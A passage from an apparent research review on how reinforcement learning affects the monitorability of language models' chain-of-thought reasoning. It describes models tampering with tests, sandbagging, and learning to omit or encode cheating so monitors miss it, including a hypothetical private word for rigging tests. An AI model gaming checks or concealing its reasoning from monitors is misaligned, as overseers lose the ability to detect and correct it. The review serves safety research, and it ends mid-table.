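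- Intervention tests add something to the prompt that may change the answer, such as a hint. The model also answers without the addition, which shows how much difference it makes. The monitor judges whether it influenced the answer.
- Process tests check whether the reasoning reveals the steps that a task requires. On a mathematics problem, for example, the monitor identifies the theorems that the model applies.
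- Outcome-property tests ask the monitor to predict something about a final response that it can't see, such as whether the model will claim to have finished a task when it lacked necessary information.

The score multiplies two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of other cases that it does not flag. If a model cheats on 5% of tasks, a monitor that never flags anything is right 95% of the time, but its score, TPR × TNR, is 0 × 1 = 0. A monitor that flags everything also scores zero. One that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest score possible by guessing.

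A monitor can score near 0.25 by guessing, or by catching a quarter of the real cases and almost never raising a false alarm. In the second case, its alarms are worth investigating.

### A hinted question, step by step

Suppose a user asks a model to do a calculation and adds, "I think the answer is 1020", and the model answers 1020. The hint may have caused this, or the model may have reached 1020 by itself, so nobody can be certain whether the monitor should flag the answer.

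OpenAI's method gets around this by asking the question many times, with and without the hint. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets out the calculation. If $p_1$ is the share of hinted answers when the hint is present and $p_0$ the share when it is absent, then at least this fraction of the hinted answers must be due to the hint:

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

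A good monitor should flag at least that fraction, so if it flags a share $f$ of the hinted answers, its true positive rate is

$$\text{TPR} = \min\left(1, \frac{f}{R}\right)$$

Suppose the model answers 1020 in 20% of attempts without the hint and in 80% with it. Then $R$ is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.75. If the monitor flags 60% of the hinted answers, its true positive rate is 0.6/0.75, or 0.8. If it also never flags an answer when there is no hint, and is right 90% of the time when the model does not follow the hint, its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

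This criterion is lenient because a monitor can get a perfect score by flagging enough of the hinted answers, whether or not the hint caused them. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It compares the model's most likely responses with and without the hint, and counts the model as relying on the hint only if adding it changes the answer to the hinted one. The hint in that study is always the correct answer. A model would rarely reach a wrong hinted answer on its own, so anyone could detect reliance on a wrong hint from the answer alone.

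### A false alarm in a frontier training run

One of OpenAI's tests was for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing worse than one can. The score on this test appeared to fall late in a large RL run on a frontier model. A real drop would be worrying, since it might mean the model had learned to sandbag without saying so.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the drop to noise. As training went on, the prompt's average effect on the model shrank towards zero, so there was less sandbagging to detect. But with only 30 attempts in each condition, some problems still showed more wrong answers with the prompt than without it by chance. The test counted these as sandbagging and penalised the monitor for missing it. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that many of the late wrong answers weren't the one the prompt had hinted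 at.

The original method kept every problem on which the intervention seemed to have a positive effect. If the true effect is zero, about half the problems will pass by luck. Requiring a larger measured effect would remove most of them, but those that remained would be the ones with the luckiest samples, so their measured effects would be too large.

The revised method therefore uses 18 attempts from each condition to decide whether a problem qualifies and the other 12 to calculate the score. A problem qualifies if its effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error. For example, if the model gives the target answer in 2 of 18 attempts without the intervention and 9 of 18 with it, the effect is 0.39 and the threshold is about 0.27, so the problem qualifies. If the model gives the target answer in only 5 of 18 attempts with the intervention, the effect is 0.17 and the threshold is 0.25,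 so the problem doesn't qualify.

Under the new rule, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified from about step 600 onwards, and OpenAI no longer reports a score for that part of the run. This removes the evidence that monitorability fell, but it doesn't show whether the model's reasoning would have revealed sandbagging late in training.

### Gains that depend on the training data

In hint tests on smaller models, monitorability has often risen early in RL, although the reward did not target it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, cite the OpenAI study and earlier work on hints for this pattern, and add that monitorability often plateaus or declines with longer training. They studied what the early gain depends on.

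The researchers used two small models already trained to write long reasoning, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B. They trained copies of each on mathematics, code, science or instruction following. For instruction following, a program checked whether each response met stated constraints. They trained other copies on all four kinds of data, or on all but instruction following. The rewards depended only on correct answers and format. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model served as the monitor, mostly on questions with hints. The table gives the average gains on science, code and general knowledge.

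| Training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All but instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figure is the highest score in the first 300 steps minus the starting score. A noisy score will usually rise above its starting value at some point even if nothing has changed, so the early gains are probably somewhat overstated. OpenAI found a similar selection problem in its own method. The overstatement affects every row, so it doesn't explain why instruction following did better than science.

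Training on a subject did not reliably make a model more monitorable on that subject. After training on science, Qwen3-4B became slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less monitorable on code and sandbagging. Monitorability also did not always rise and fall with ability, since training on instruction-following data made the 1.5-billion-parameter model more monitorable but substantially worse at solving problems. Among models that had not trained on such data, those that followed instructions better were not more monitorable.

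Xiong and colleagues also trained each model for 600 steps on the other three kinds of data, then for 600 steps on instruction following. The peak score was 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and 0.566 for the smaller model, compared with 0.633 and 0.500 when they mixed all four kinds from the start. The difference for Qwen3-4B is tiny, and the two-stage models had 1,200 steps of training instead of 800. The comparison with models trained without instruction-following data is more convincing, because those peaked at only 0.542 and 0.420.

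### Longer contexts and harder problems

In another set of runs, the researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 400 steps and changed either the maximum length of its responses or the difficulty of the problems.

| Training condition | Mathematics | Code | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4,096 tokens | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Up to 6,144 tokens | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
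| Up to 8,192 tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Easy problems | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Medium problems | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Hard problems | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

A longer limit on reasoning during training made the model slightly better at solving problems but less monitorable, mostly on code. Xiong and colleagues think the longer limit encourages rambling, repetitive reasoning in which the useful parts are harder to find. OpenAI's study instead varied how much a finished model reasons when it answers, so the two results can't be compared directly.

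Training on hard problems brought a negligible gain. The researchers' explanation is that the model seldom solved these problems, so RL had few successes to reinforce and the model's way of reasoning never stabilized. The mathematics score of 0.06 is far below chance, so the monitor must have flagged almost none of the real cases or nearly all of the others. Reasoning that never mentions the hint could produce such a low score.

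Both models were also less monitorable on larger logic puzzles than on smaller ones, and on graduate-level science than on ordinary college science. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that harder tasks force a model to write its reasoning down as working memory. When a model can't solve a problem, it may have little genuine reasoning to write and may be more likely to rely on a hint. So the need for working memory makes reasoning informative about a calculation only if the model can carry out that calculation.

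### Why the score might rise

RL usually makes a model more predictable, and Xiong and colleagues think that this accounts for part of the gain. They measured predictability with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has a probability of 95% and the other 5%, it is about 0.29 bits. On most tests, versions of a model with lower entropy were more monitorable. For the smaller model on medical questions, the correlation was −0.82. A model that has settled on a few ways of working through a problem may be easier to follow than one that does it differently every time.

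The correlation doesn't show that lower entropy causes the gain. It comes from comparing saved versions of the same models, and entropy tends to fall as RL continues. Anything else that changes steadily over a run will correlate with entropy.

The more monitorable versions of the models attended more to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, and attention from the answer to the reasoning correlated negatively with the score. The researchers had expected monitorable models to attend more to their reasoning while writing the answer.

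This could be partly an effect of the test. The hint is in the prompt, so a model that pays more attention to the prompt is more likely to mention it. Such a model could score well even if it chose its answer before writing the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues call this a "false sense of monitorability".

To check, they changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning to see whether the model changed its answer to match. Versions of Qwen3-4B that did well on this check also tended to do well on the hint tests. For the smaller model, the two measures agreed on mathematics but much less consistently elsewhere. The gains in Qwen3-4B are therefore more likely to reflect a real connection between reasoning and answer.

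### Tasks that a model can learn without reasoning

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* measures that connection directly. Its main experiments use Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-tuned model that had not yet learned to write long reasoning. The researchers trained it separately on each of 40 puzzle-like tasks, such as transforming a matrix or counting bits, and rewarded only the answer.

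To find out whether the model uses its reasoning, they cut the text off after $k$ tokens and made the model answer immediately. Let $p_k$ be the probability that it then gives its original answer, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ tokens. The causal importance of the reasoning is the average difference between the two:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If a model assigns its final answer a probability of 90% before it writes anything, and this never changes, its CIR is zero. If the probability is 10% for the first three quarters of the text and 90% after that, its CIR is about 0.4 bits.

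The other measure, sufficiency, is whether the reasoning leads to the same answer without the question. The researchers deleted the answer from the text and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning scored 1 if GPT-4o-mini reached the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise.

Over the RL runs, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model's answers on those tasks were largely fixed before it began to reason. On the matrix task, its accuracy improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan that left out the intermediate matrices.

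The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned was on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than the one that answered immediately. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. RL seems to have preserved useful reasoning mainly on tasks that required it. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

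Low sufficiency is weaker evidence against monitoring than low causal importance, because the sufficiency test leaves out the question, which a real monitor would normally have. For example, "Swap the first and third rows, then drop the last column" would fail the test because nobody could work out the answer without the matrix, but it explains the solution to a monitor that can see the matrix.

### A few worked examples before RL

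The same study shows how much the starting point matters. The researchers took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and, before RL, fine-tuned the model on the text of explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the separate final answers.

| Explanations before RL | Causal importance after RL | Sufficiency after RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | About 0.18–0.28 | About 0.45–0.5 |
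| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the explanations and reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Even the few examples kept sufficiency from collapsing. This fits the view that RL reinforces the habits a model starts with. RL doesn't reward a model for making vague reasoning more precise, but a model that already uses real intermediate steps can improve its answers by doing those steps better.

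The researchers could also raise both measures without o3-mini's help by adding either one to the reward. Further training can apparently restore lost informativeness too. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) took three models whose reasoning had been deliberately degraded and recovered most or all of the loss by training them to strengthen the link between reasoning and output.

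### Chess moves and the reasoning before them

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports an even sharper contrast between two kinds of fine-tuning. The researchers started with Qwen2.5 7B, which is bad at chess. One kind of fine-tuning used examples that gave a position and the best move, with no reasoning. The other used examples that gave a line of four to six moves (counting each side's moves separately) and ended with the resulting change in a chess engine's evaluation. The researchers then used RL to reward the model for good moves and for related tasks, such as listing a piece's legal moves.

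The model that had learned single moves became inconsistent during RL. In one case, it considered moving its king to f2, discussed its rooks, and then played b2 to b3, a pawn move it had never mentioned. The researchers suggest that this model had become good at choosing a move in a single pass but was poor at putting its reasons into words. Learning whole lines may have taught the other model to follow the consequences of a move, which it could then do in text.

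The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, rated reasoning from 1 to 10 for effectiveness, efficiency and agreement with the chosen move. The table gives the average of the three ratings. The large runs used twice as many RL problems as the small ones and four times as much fine-tuning data, or eight times as much when they combined both kinds.

| Fine-tuning data | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Single moves, small run | 4.6 | 2.1 |
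| Single moves and other chess data, small run | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| Lines, small run | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Lines and other chess data, small run | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Single moves and other chess data, large run | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Lines and other chess data, large run | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Both in turn, large run | 5.1 | 4.8 |

Starting with lines of play preserved the quality of the reasoning only in the large runs. In the small runs, quality fell whatever the starting data, though it fell least with the mixture built around lines of play. Starting with the right kind of data may not be enough unless there is plenty of it. The quality ratings are also rough. The judge's scores for agreement between reasoning and move correlated at 0.68 and 0.43 with those of two of the researchers, and its other scores matched theirs less well.

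In the large run with single moves, RL made the model's statements about the board much more accurate, even as they had less to do with the move it played. The share of moves mentioned in the reasoning that were legal rose from 48% to 83%. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* found a similar pattern in a very small Qwen model trained on school mathematics, where RL removed errors from individual steps without necessarily making the whole solution valid.

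### Planting a mistake in the reasoning

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested larger sets of open models by starting a model's reasoning with a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer, then letting the model continue. To count as faithful, the model had to be consistent, meaning that it gave a reason whenever it departed from the earlier text, and the planted argument had to change the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer.

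For two families of models, they could compare versions from different stages of training.

| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| After fine-tuning | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| After RL alone | 58.7% | Not tested |
| After fine-tuning and RL | 46.3% | 50.9% |

RL after fine-tuning lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points in both families, while RL alone left MiMo about as faithful as its base model. The drop after fine-tuning complicates the hopeful conclusion from the puzzle and chess studies, because the models that became less faithful had learned from examples before RL.

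However, the test may put RL at an unusual disadvantage. A model that drops the planted mistake without saying so and gives the right answer counts as unfaithful, and rewarding right answers encourages this behavior. Under the formal definition, a model fails even if it points out the mistake and returns to its original answer, because the planted text had no effect on its conclusion. Most failures were of consistency rather than influence, so this doesn't account for the whole result. But some of the decline could come from models getting better at resisting bad arguments rather than from models hiding their own reasoning.

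The same trend appears in models that handle images. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that agreement between reasoning and answer, as judged by another language model, generally declined during RL, even on ordinary inputs.

### How the results fit together

Much of the conflict disappears when each test is applied to the same reasoning. Suppose a model responds to the earlier hint by writing, "The user suggests 1020. That seems plausible, so I'll go with it." A monitor can tell at once that the hint influenced the answer, so the text does well on OpenAI's kind of test. If the model had settled on 1020 before it wrote anything, the text has a causal importance near zero. The text is also insufficient when the answer is deleted and the question is withheld.

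Suppose the model writes out a complete calculation that ends in 1020 and never mentions the hint. The calculation may be sufficient, and cutting it short may even change the answer, but it contains no sign of the hint's influence for a monitor to detect. RL could therefore raise one score and lower another in the same model. The attention measurements from Xiong and colleagues suggest something similar, since hint scores rose while the answer attended less to the reasoning.

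The choice of task matters because RL can improve what a model does in a single pass through the network as well as its written reasoning. A model can learn to choose a chess move or transform a small matrix without writing anything out. Once it has, a reward for correct answers does nothing to keep the text connected to those answers. Newer frontier models seem able to do more and more in a single pass.

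The data used to train models before reinforcement learning probably explains why some small models lost informative reasoning and others didn't. The models that Xiong and colleagues used had already learned to reason at length. Qwen2.5-3B had not, and training it first on a few dozen good explanations changed the outcome. However, MiMo and Olmo show that earlier fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that reasoning stays informative. It may matter whether the examples teach steps that the model needs to get the answer, as lines of play do, or only the style of reasoning.

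Scale is the hardest difference to judge. Nearly all the controlled comparisons use models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, while the main evidence from a frontier run comes from OpenAI. Larger models can do more in a single forward pass, which should reduce their need for reasoning text, but developers also give them longer tasks, which should increase that need.

### Odd text that still carries information

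Monitoring fails if the text leaves out relevant information or if the monitor can't understand it. Guan and colleagues point out that some omissions are harmless. For example, a model multiplying long numbers can leave out that 2 × 2 is 4, because the monitor already knows it.

If a model develops a private vocabulary, a monitor may misunderstand its reasoning text. Suppose a coding model starts to write "vantage" whenever it is about to make a test pass by returning the expected value. A monitor that reads the word in its ordinary sense will miss the cheating, and its detection score will fall. If developers then show the monitor twenty transcripts in which "vantage" came before a cheat, it can learn the connection, and the score will recover with no change to the model. This works only while the model uses the word consistently and the developers have another way to detect the cheating.

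The chess model, by contrast, wrote in ordinary English about its king and rooks before moving a pawn. A better monitor would not have helped, because the text did not contain the reason for the move. Vocabulary drift like o3's is therefore a poor guide to whether reasoning remains informative. A developer who tracked only readability would worry about the coding model, whose reasoning still revealed what it was doing, and overlook the chess model.

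## What happens when training rewards the reasoning text itself

The chess model's reasoning stopped matching its moves because the reward depended only on the moves. A developer might respond by grading the reasoning too, and penalising anything alarming in it, such as a plan to rig a test. The penalty trains the model to change what it writes, but not necessarily what it does.

### Grading the text as well as the result

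If $z$ is the reasoning and $o$ is the output, the reward in such a run has two terms:

$$R = R_{\text{output}}(o) + R_{\text{text}}(z)$$

Outcome-based RL rewards a model only for its results, not its reasoning text. OpenAI compares reasoning in that setting to private thought, which nobody punishes. Writing that it plans to cheat doesn't lower the model's reward, and may help it carry out the plan. If training also penalises such sentences, the model can earn a higher reward by leaving them out, even if it still cheats.

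Take a coding model that makes 16 attempts at a task and is able to tamper with the tests.

| Kind of attempt | Number | Reward for passing the tests | Reward for passing without alarming a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine fix | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheat that the reasoning mentions | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheat that the reasoning does not mention | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Failure | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With the monitor in the reward, the formula DeepSeek used for R1-Zero gives each of the six successful attempts an advantage of about 1.29 and each of the other ten about −0.77. Each silent cheat gets as much reinforcement as each genuine fix. If tampering is easier for the model than repairing the code, silent cheating may well eventually become more common than genuine fixes.

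Not every reward for text has this effect. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* proposes a framework for telling in advance which ones will. It classifies the two reward terms as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict, and predicts this effect when they conflict. They conflict in the example because the model would lose its reward if it described the easiest way to pass the tests. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward for R1 is probably close to orthogonal, since a model can describe a cheat as easily in English as in a mixture of English and Chinese.

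### OpenAI's coding experiment

Developers are tempted to train on a model's reasoning because it can reveal misbehavior that the model's actions and outputs do not. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes using GPT-4o to monitor an OpenAI frontier model during its training on programming tasks. The frontier model found two ways to avoid running the tests. A monitor that saw only its actions and outputs caught 60% of these cases, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%.

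The researchers then trained a less advanced model to fix small programs with failing tests, and rewarded it whenever all the tests passed. They instructed the model not to change the tests but did not prevent it from doing so. They counted an attempt as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after they restored the original tests. The model cheated more and more as training went on, and its reasoning plainly showed the cheating. By halfway through the run, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly every case.

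In another run, an attempt earned the reward only if it also avoided triggering that monitor. This model wrote more genuine solutions than the first one throughout training, and it cheated less. But it still cheated fairly often, and the share of its cheats that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero.

A developer could instead leave the reasoning alone and use the monitor as a filter, letting the model try again until the monitor accepts a solution. Baker and colleagues simulated this with up to 32 tries. Early in training, the penalised model still did better, producing more genuine solutions than the filtered model and no more accepted cheats. From about a quarter of the way through, its accepted cheats rose quickly, while those of the filtered model stayed low. However, filtering took many tries, and midway through training the unpenalised model often failed to produce an acceptable solution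 in 32.

In principle, the developer could apply the penalty and stop at the quarter mark. But the researchers found that point only because they had an independent test for cheating. Most real training has no such test, so when a monitor stops flagging cheating, developers can't tell whether the model has stopped cheating or only stopped mentioning it. The researchers suggest leaving the reasoning out of the reward and accepting a "monitorability tax", such as a slightly weaker or more expensive model.

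The experiment overstates the danger in one respect, because the monitor never saw the model's actions. Anyone who looked at the edited tests would have noticed the cheating. More elaborate cheats may also need written planning, which would make them harder to carry out without mentioning them in the reasoning text. How long that protection lasts depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

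### Accidents at Google and Anthropic

OpenAI's researchers penalised reasoning on purpose, but Google did so by accident in a small training run, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the run and gives it as an example of why Google does not penalise its models' reasoning. The details are in Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

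Over the run, characteristics of reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words about hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

The 61% is a fall in vocabulary, and it probably exaggerates how many hacks went unmentioned. If there were 100 hacks at the start and 126 at the end, the number the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number it left out would have risen from 11 to 46. These figures are rough because the 26% refers to signs of hacking, not a count of hacks. Nearly two thirds of the hacks still came with some mention at the end, so the reasoning still had some use. But a monitor that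 only counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the hacking got worse.

Anthropic has disclosed a similar accident, in which some of its models' reasoning reached the system that assigned rewards. The effect depends on how the graders used the text. A program that runs unit tests gives the same score whatever the reasoning contains, but a language model that grades the whole transcript might mark an attempt down for an objectionable plan even if its instructions never mention reasoning. It is hard to tell from later transcripts whether training taught the models to hide their cheating, because they would admit to cheating less often whether they cheated less or just stopped mentioning it. Google could tell these apart because it had a comparable run without the leak and could recognise hacks from the solutions.

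### A small model that could not learn a private code

A model only has to leave something out to conceal a simple cheat, but continuing to do useful calculations in text that nobody can follow is much harder. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes an attempt to teach a model to reason in this illegible way. The experimenter trained the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B with RL on 7,500 mathematics problems, rewarding it both for correct answers and for reasoning that did not look like mathematics or English.

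Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the illegibility of each attempt from 0 to 1. Ordinary algebra scored 0, a solution with most of its vowels removed scored 0.41, and a string of random characters scored 1. In some of the runs, a properly formatted attempt earned

$$R = 0.5 + \text{illegibility} \times (1 + \text{correctness})$$

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A legible correct solution therefore earned 0.5, complete nonsense with a wrong answer earned 1.5, and complete nonsense with a right answer earned 2.5. The model had a strong incentive to write illegibly, and a further one to get the answer right while doing so.

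With a weak version of the rater, the model kept its ordinary reasoning and added enough nonsense to get a high illegibility score. With a stricter version, it wrote similar nonsense for every problem, and its accuracy stayed only slightly above that of a model trained to answer without reasoning. Training for about 4,000 steps, ten times as long as the model had needed to get high scores from the weak rater, did not help. Even the longest of these runs was far less accurate than very short runs with legible reasoning.

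One commenter predicted that a model with 1.5 billion parameters is between 10 and 1,000 times too small to develop a code it can calculate in. RL can reinforce only what a model tries, and a small model may never find such a code. Larger models have come closer. Fang and Marks trained a 70-billion-parameter model that learned to answer multi-step questions in ROT-13. Kirchner and colleagues trained a GPT-4-family model whose solutions became barely possible for people to follow, without any reward for illegibility.

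Size probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Fang and Marks had to provide tens of thousands of enciphered examples, because even the full DeepSeek-R1 could not reason in the cipher when they just asked it to. A large model trained by RL alone might also struggle to start reasoning in code. The experimenter also did not search thoroughly for settings that might have worked against the stricter rater. Still, taken together with OpenAI's experiment, the result suggests that models learn to omit things far more easily than to encode them.

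### Penalties for length

A length penalty depends only on how long the reasoning is, but it can still change the content. Developers have a commercial reason to use one, since every token costs money and takes time to generate. Baker and colleagues warned that length penalties could move reasoning out of the text and into the activations, though they had not yet seen this happen. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, so shortening them would probably make monitoring harder.

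Anwar and colleagues measured this cost in their study of repair, because they first needed a damaged model. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to answer science questions correctly with less reasoning. A language model then rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. They combined the two ratings as

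$$M = \sqrt{\text{coverage} \times \text{legibility}}$$

so that a chain with a coverage of 3 and a legibility of 4 would score about 3.46.

| Test | Before the penalty | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

On GPQA Diamond, the average chain shrank from 71 sentences to 24, while the rating fell by only 0.31 points. But the rating covers only reasoning that the answer needs. If a model used to remark that a question looked like part of an evaluation, a length penalty could remove the remark without lowering the rating, and a safety team might care more about that remark than about the chemistry reasoning.

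### What open-weight developers do

Companies that publish their models' weights often describe how they trained them, which gives a partial view of common practice. Nearly all of them start by fine-tuning on selected examples of reasoning. For Qwen3, Alibaba discarded examples that showed guesswork, contained incomprehensible text, or reached a different conclusion from the final answer. Such filters are sensible, but they can go wrong when a model can fool the program that checks answers. If the filter also removes reasoning that admits to fooling the checker, the next model learns from the remaining examples to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

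Some developers also grade the reasoning during RL. DeepSeek graded R1's helpfulness on the final response alone, but graded its harmlessness on the reasoning as well. MiniMax trained M1's reasoning so heavily against a reward model that M1 learned to exploit the reward model's bias toward long text, and MiniMax had to recalibrate the reward model repeatedly. Moonshot, by contrast, penalized length so harshly when training the original Kimi K2 that the model's reasoning runs to a paragraph at most.

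It is unclear from the accounts of Qwen3 and Nvidia's Llama Nemotron whether the graders in the last stage of training saw the models' reasoning. For GLM-4.5, Zhipu trained separate models for reasoning, conversation and agent tasks, then distilled them into one. Training could have put different pressure on each model's reasoning, so a test of GLM-4.5's reasoning on mathematics problems may be a poor guide to how it reasons as an agent.

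These practices weaken the argument that such models stay legible without help, and they are hard for an open-weight developer to give up. Baker and colleagues suggest that a company could leave the raw reasoning alone and show users a summary written by another model. That works for a hosted service, but anyone who runs open weights can read the raw reasoning, so the developer has a reason to make it presentable.

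### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

A penalty on bad content teaches a model to leave things out. The opposite approach is to reward reasoning for being informative about the output, whether the output is good or bad. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, use a standard measure, conditional mutual information. With $X$ for the prompt, $Z$ for the reasoning and $O$ for the output, it is

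$$I(O;Z \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(o \mid x, z)}{\pi(o \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the model's own probability. In words, it is how much easier the output is to predict for someone who has read the reasoning as well as the prompt. To turn this into a reward, the researchers sample $n$ attempts at the same prompt and check how well each attempt's reasoning predicts its own output, compared with the reasoning from the whole group:

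$$r_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\,\ln\frac{p_i}{\bar{p}_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of output $i$ after its own chain of thought, $\bar{p}_i$ is its average probability across all $n$ chains of thought, and $T_i$ is the output's length in tokens. If a one-token answer has a probability of 80% after its own chain of thought and 20% after each of three others, the average is 35% and the reward is ln(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. However good the reasoning sounds, the reward is zero if the answer has a probability of 80% after all four.

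The reward needs no labels and no monitor, so it gives the model no particular monitor to evade. But it does not guarantee monitorability. What the reasoning reveals about the output has two parts:

$$I_{\text{total}} = I_{\text{property}} + I_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $I_{\text{property}}$ is the information about the property a monitor checks, such as whether the code cheats, and $I_{\text{rest}}$ is the information about everything else in the output. Reasoning that reveals only which variable names the code will use raises $I_{\text{rest}}$ and leaves $I_{\text{property}}$ at zero. A private encoding shared by the reasoning and the output would also earn the reward.

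The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters and three faulty graders. The coding grader ran only the tests the model had seen, the mathematics grader accepted any negative number, and the third grader checked whether a theorem translated into the formal language Lean would compile, but not whether the translation kept the theorem's meaning. On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even when the reward ignored the reasoning, so the reasoning text can diverge from the model's behaviour even when training doesn't grade it.

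Rewarding the model for satisfying the monitor made the monitor less accurate on all three tasks. On the coding task, the model cheated less for about 400 steps and then went back to cheating without being detected, much as in OpenAI's experiment. When Anwar and colleagues added the mutual-information reward, the monitor stayed accurate, though less reliably on Lean. The model stopped cheating on the coding task, never started on the mathematics task, and cheated less on Lean.

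| Reward | Coverage: coding | Coverage: mathematics | Coverage: Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility was above 3.9 out of 4 in all of these runs, so a developer who checked only whether the text was readable would not have noticed a problem. Coverage can also be misleading, since it rose on coding and mathematics when the model was trained to satisfy the monitor, even though the monitor was getting worse. A judge that looks for reasoning in support of the answer can evidently give high scores to a convincing but false explanation, which is a reason for caution about the scores in the length-penalty experiment.

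The researchers also tested whether a model would game the new reward if it knew about it. When they told GPT-OSS-120B that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of reasoning chains that stated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. The repetition barely raised the reward, and a judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of attempts. A more capable model that worked out the objective for itself might find a more effective way to game it.

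### Repairing three damaged models

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the October 2026 study, Anwar and colleagues dropped the task reward altogether and used mutual information to repair models afterwards. The objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \text{LCVaR}_\alpha(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\chi^2}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \epsilon$$

LCVaR is an average over the least informative share $\alpha$ of the chains, here 75%, so the model can't do well just by improving chains that were already clear. The constraint compares the trained model $\pi_\theta$ with its starting version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and limits how much the output may change given the same prompt and reasoning. If a plan used to lead to a certain kind of code, it should still do so. This discourages the model from giving old words new private meanings.

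The model with the length penalty recovered only part of its lost monitorability. With the looser of two constraints, training restored 56.3% of the lost score on GPQA Diamond while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. It restored 42.4% on MMLU-Pro and 23.6% on AIME. The paper's summary overstates the results on MMLU-Pro and AIME by describing the recovery as most or all of the lost monitorability.

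The next model had learned to pass visible coding tests while evading a monitor.

| Measure | Before repair | Mutual information alone | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
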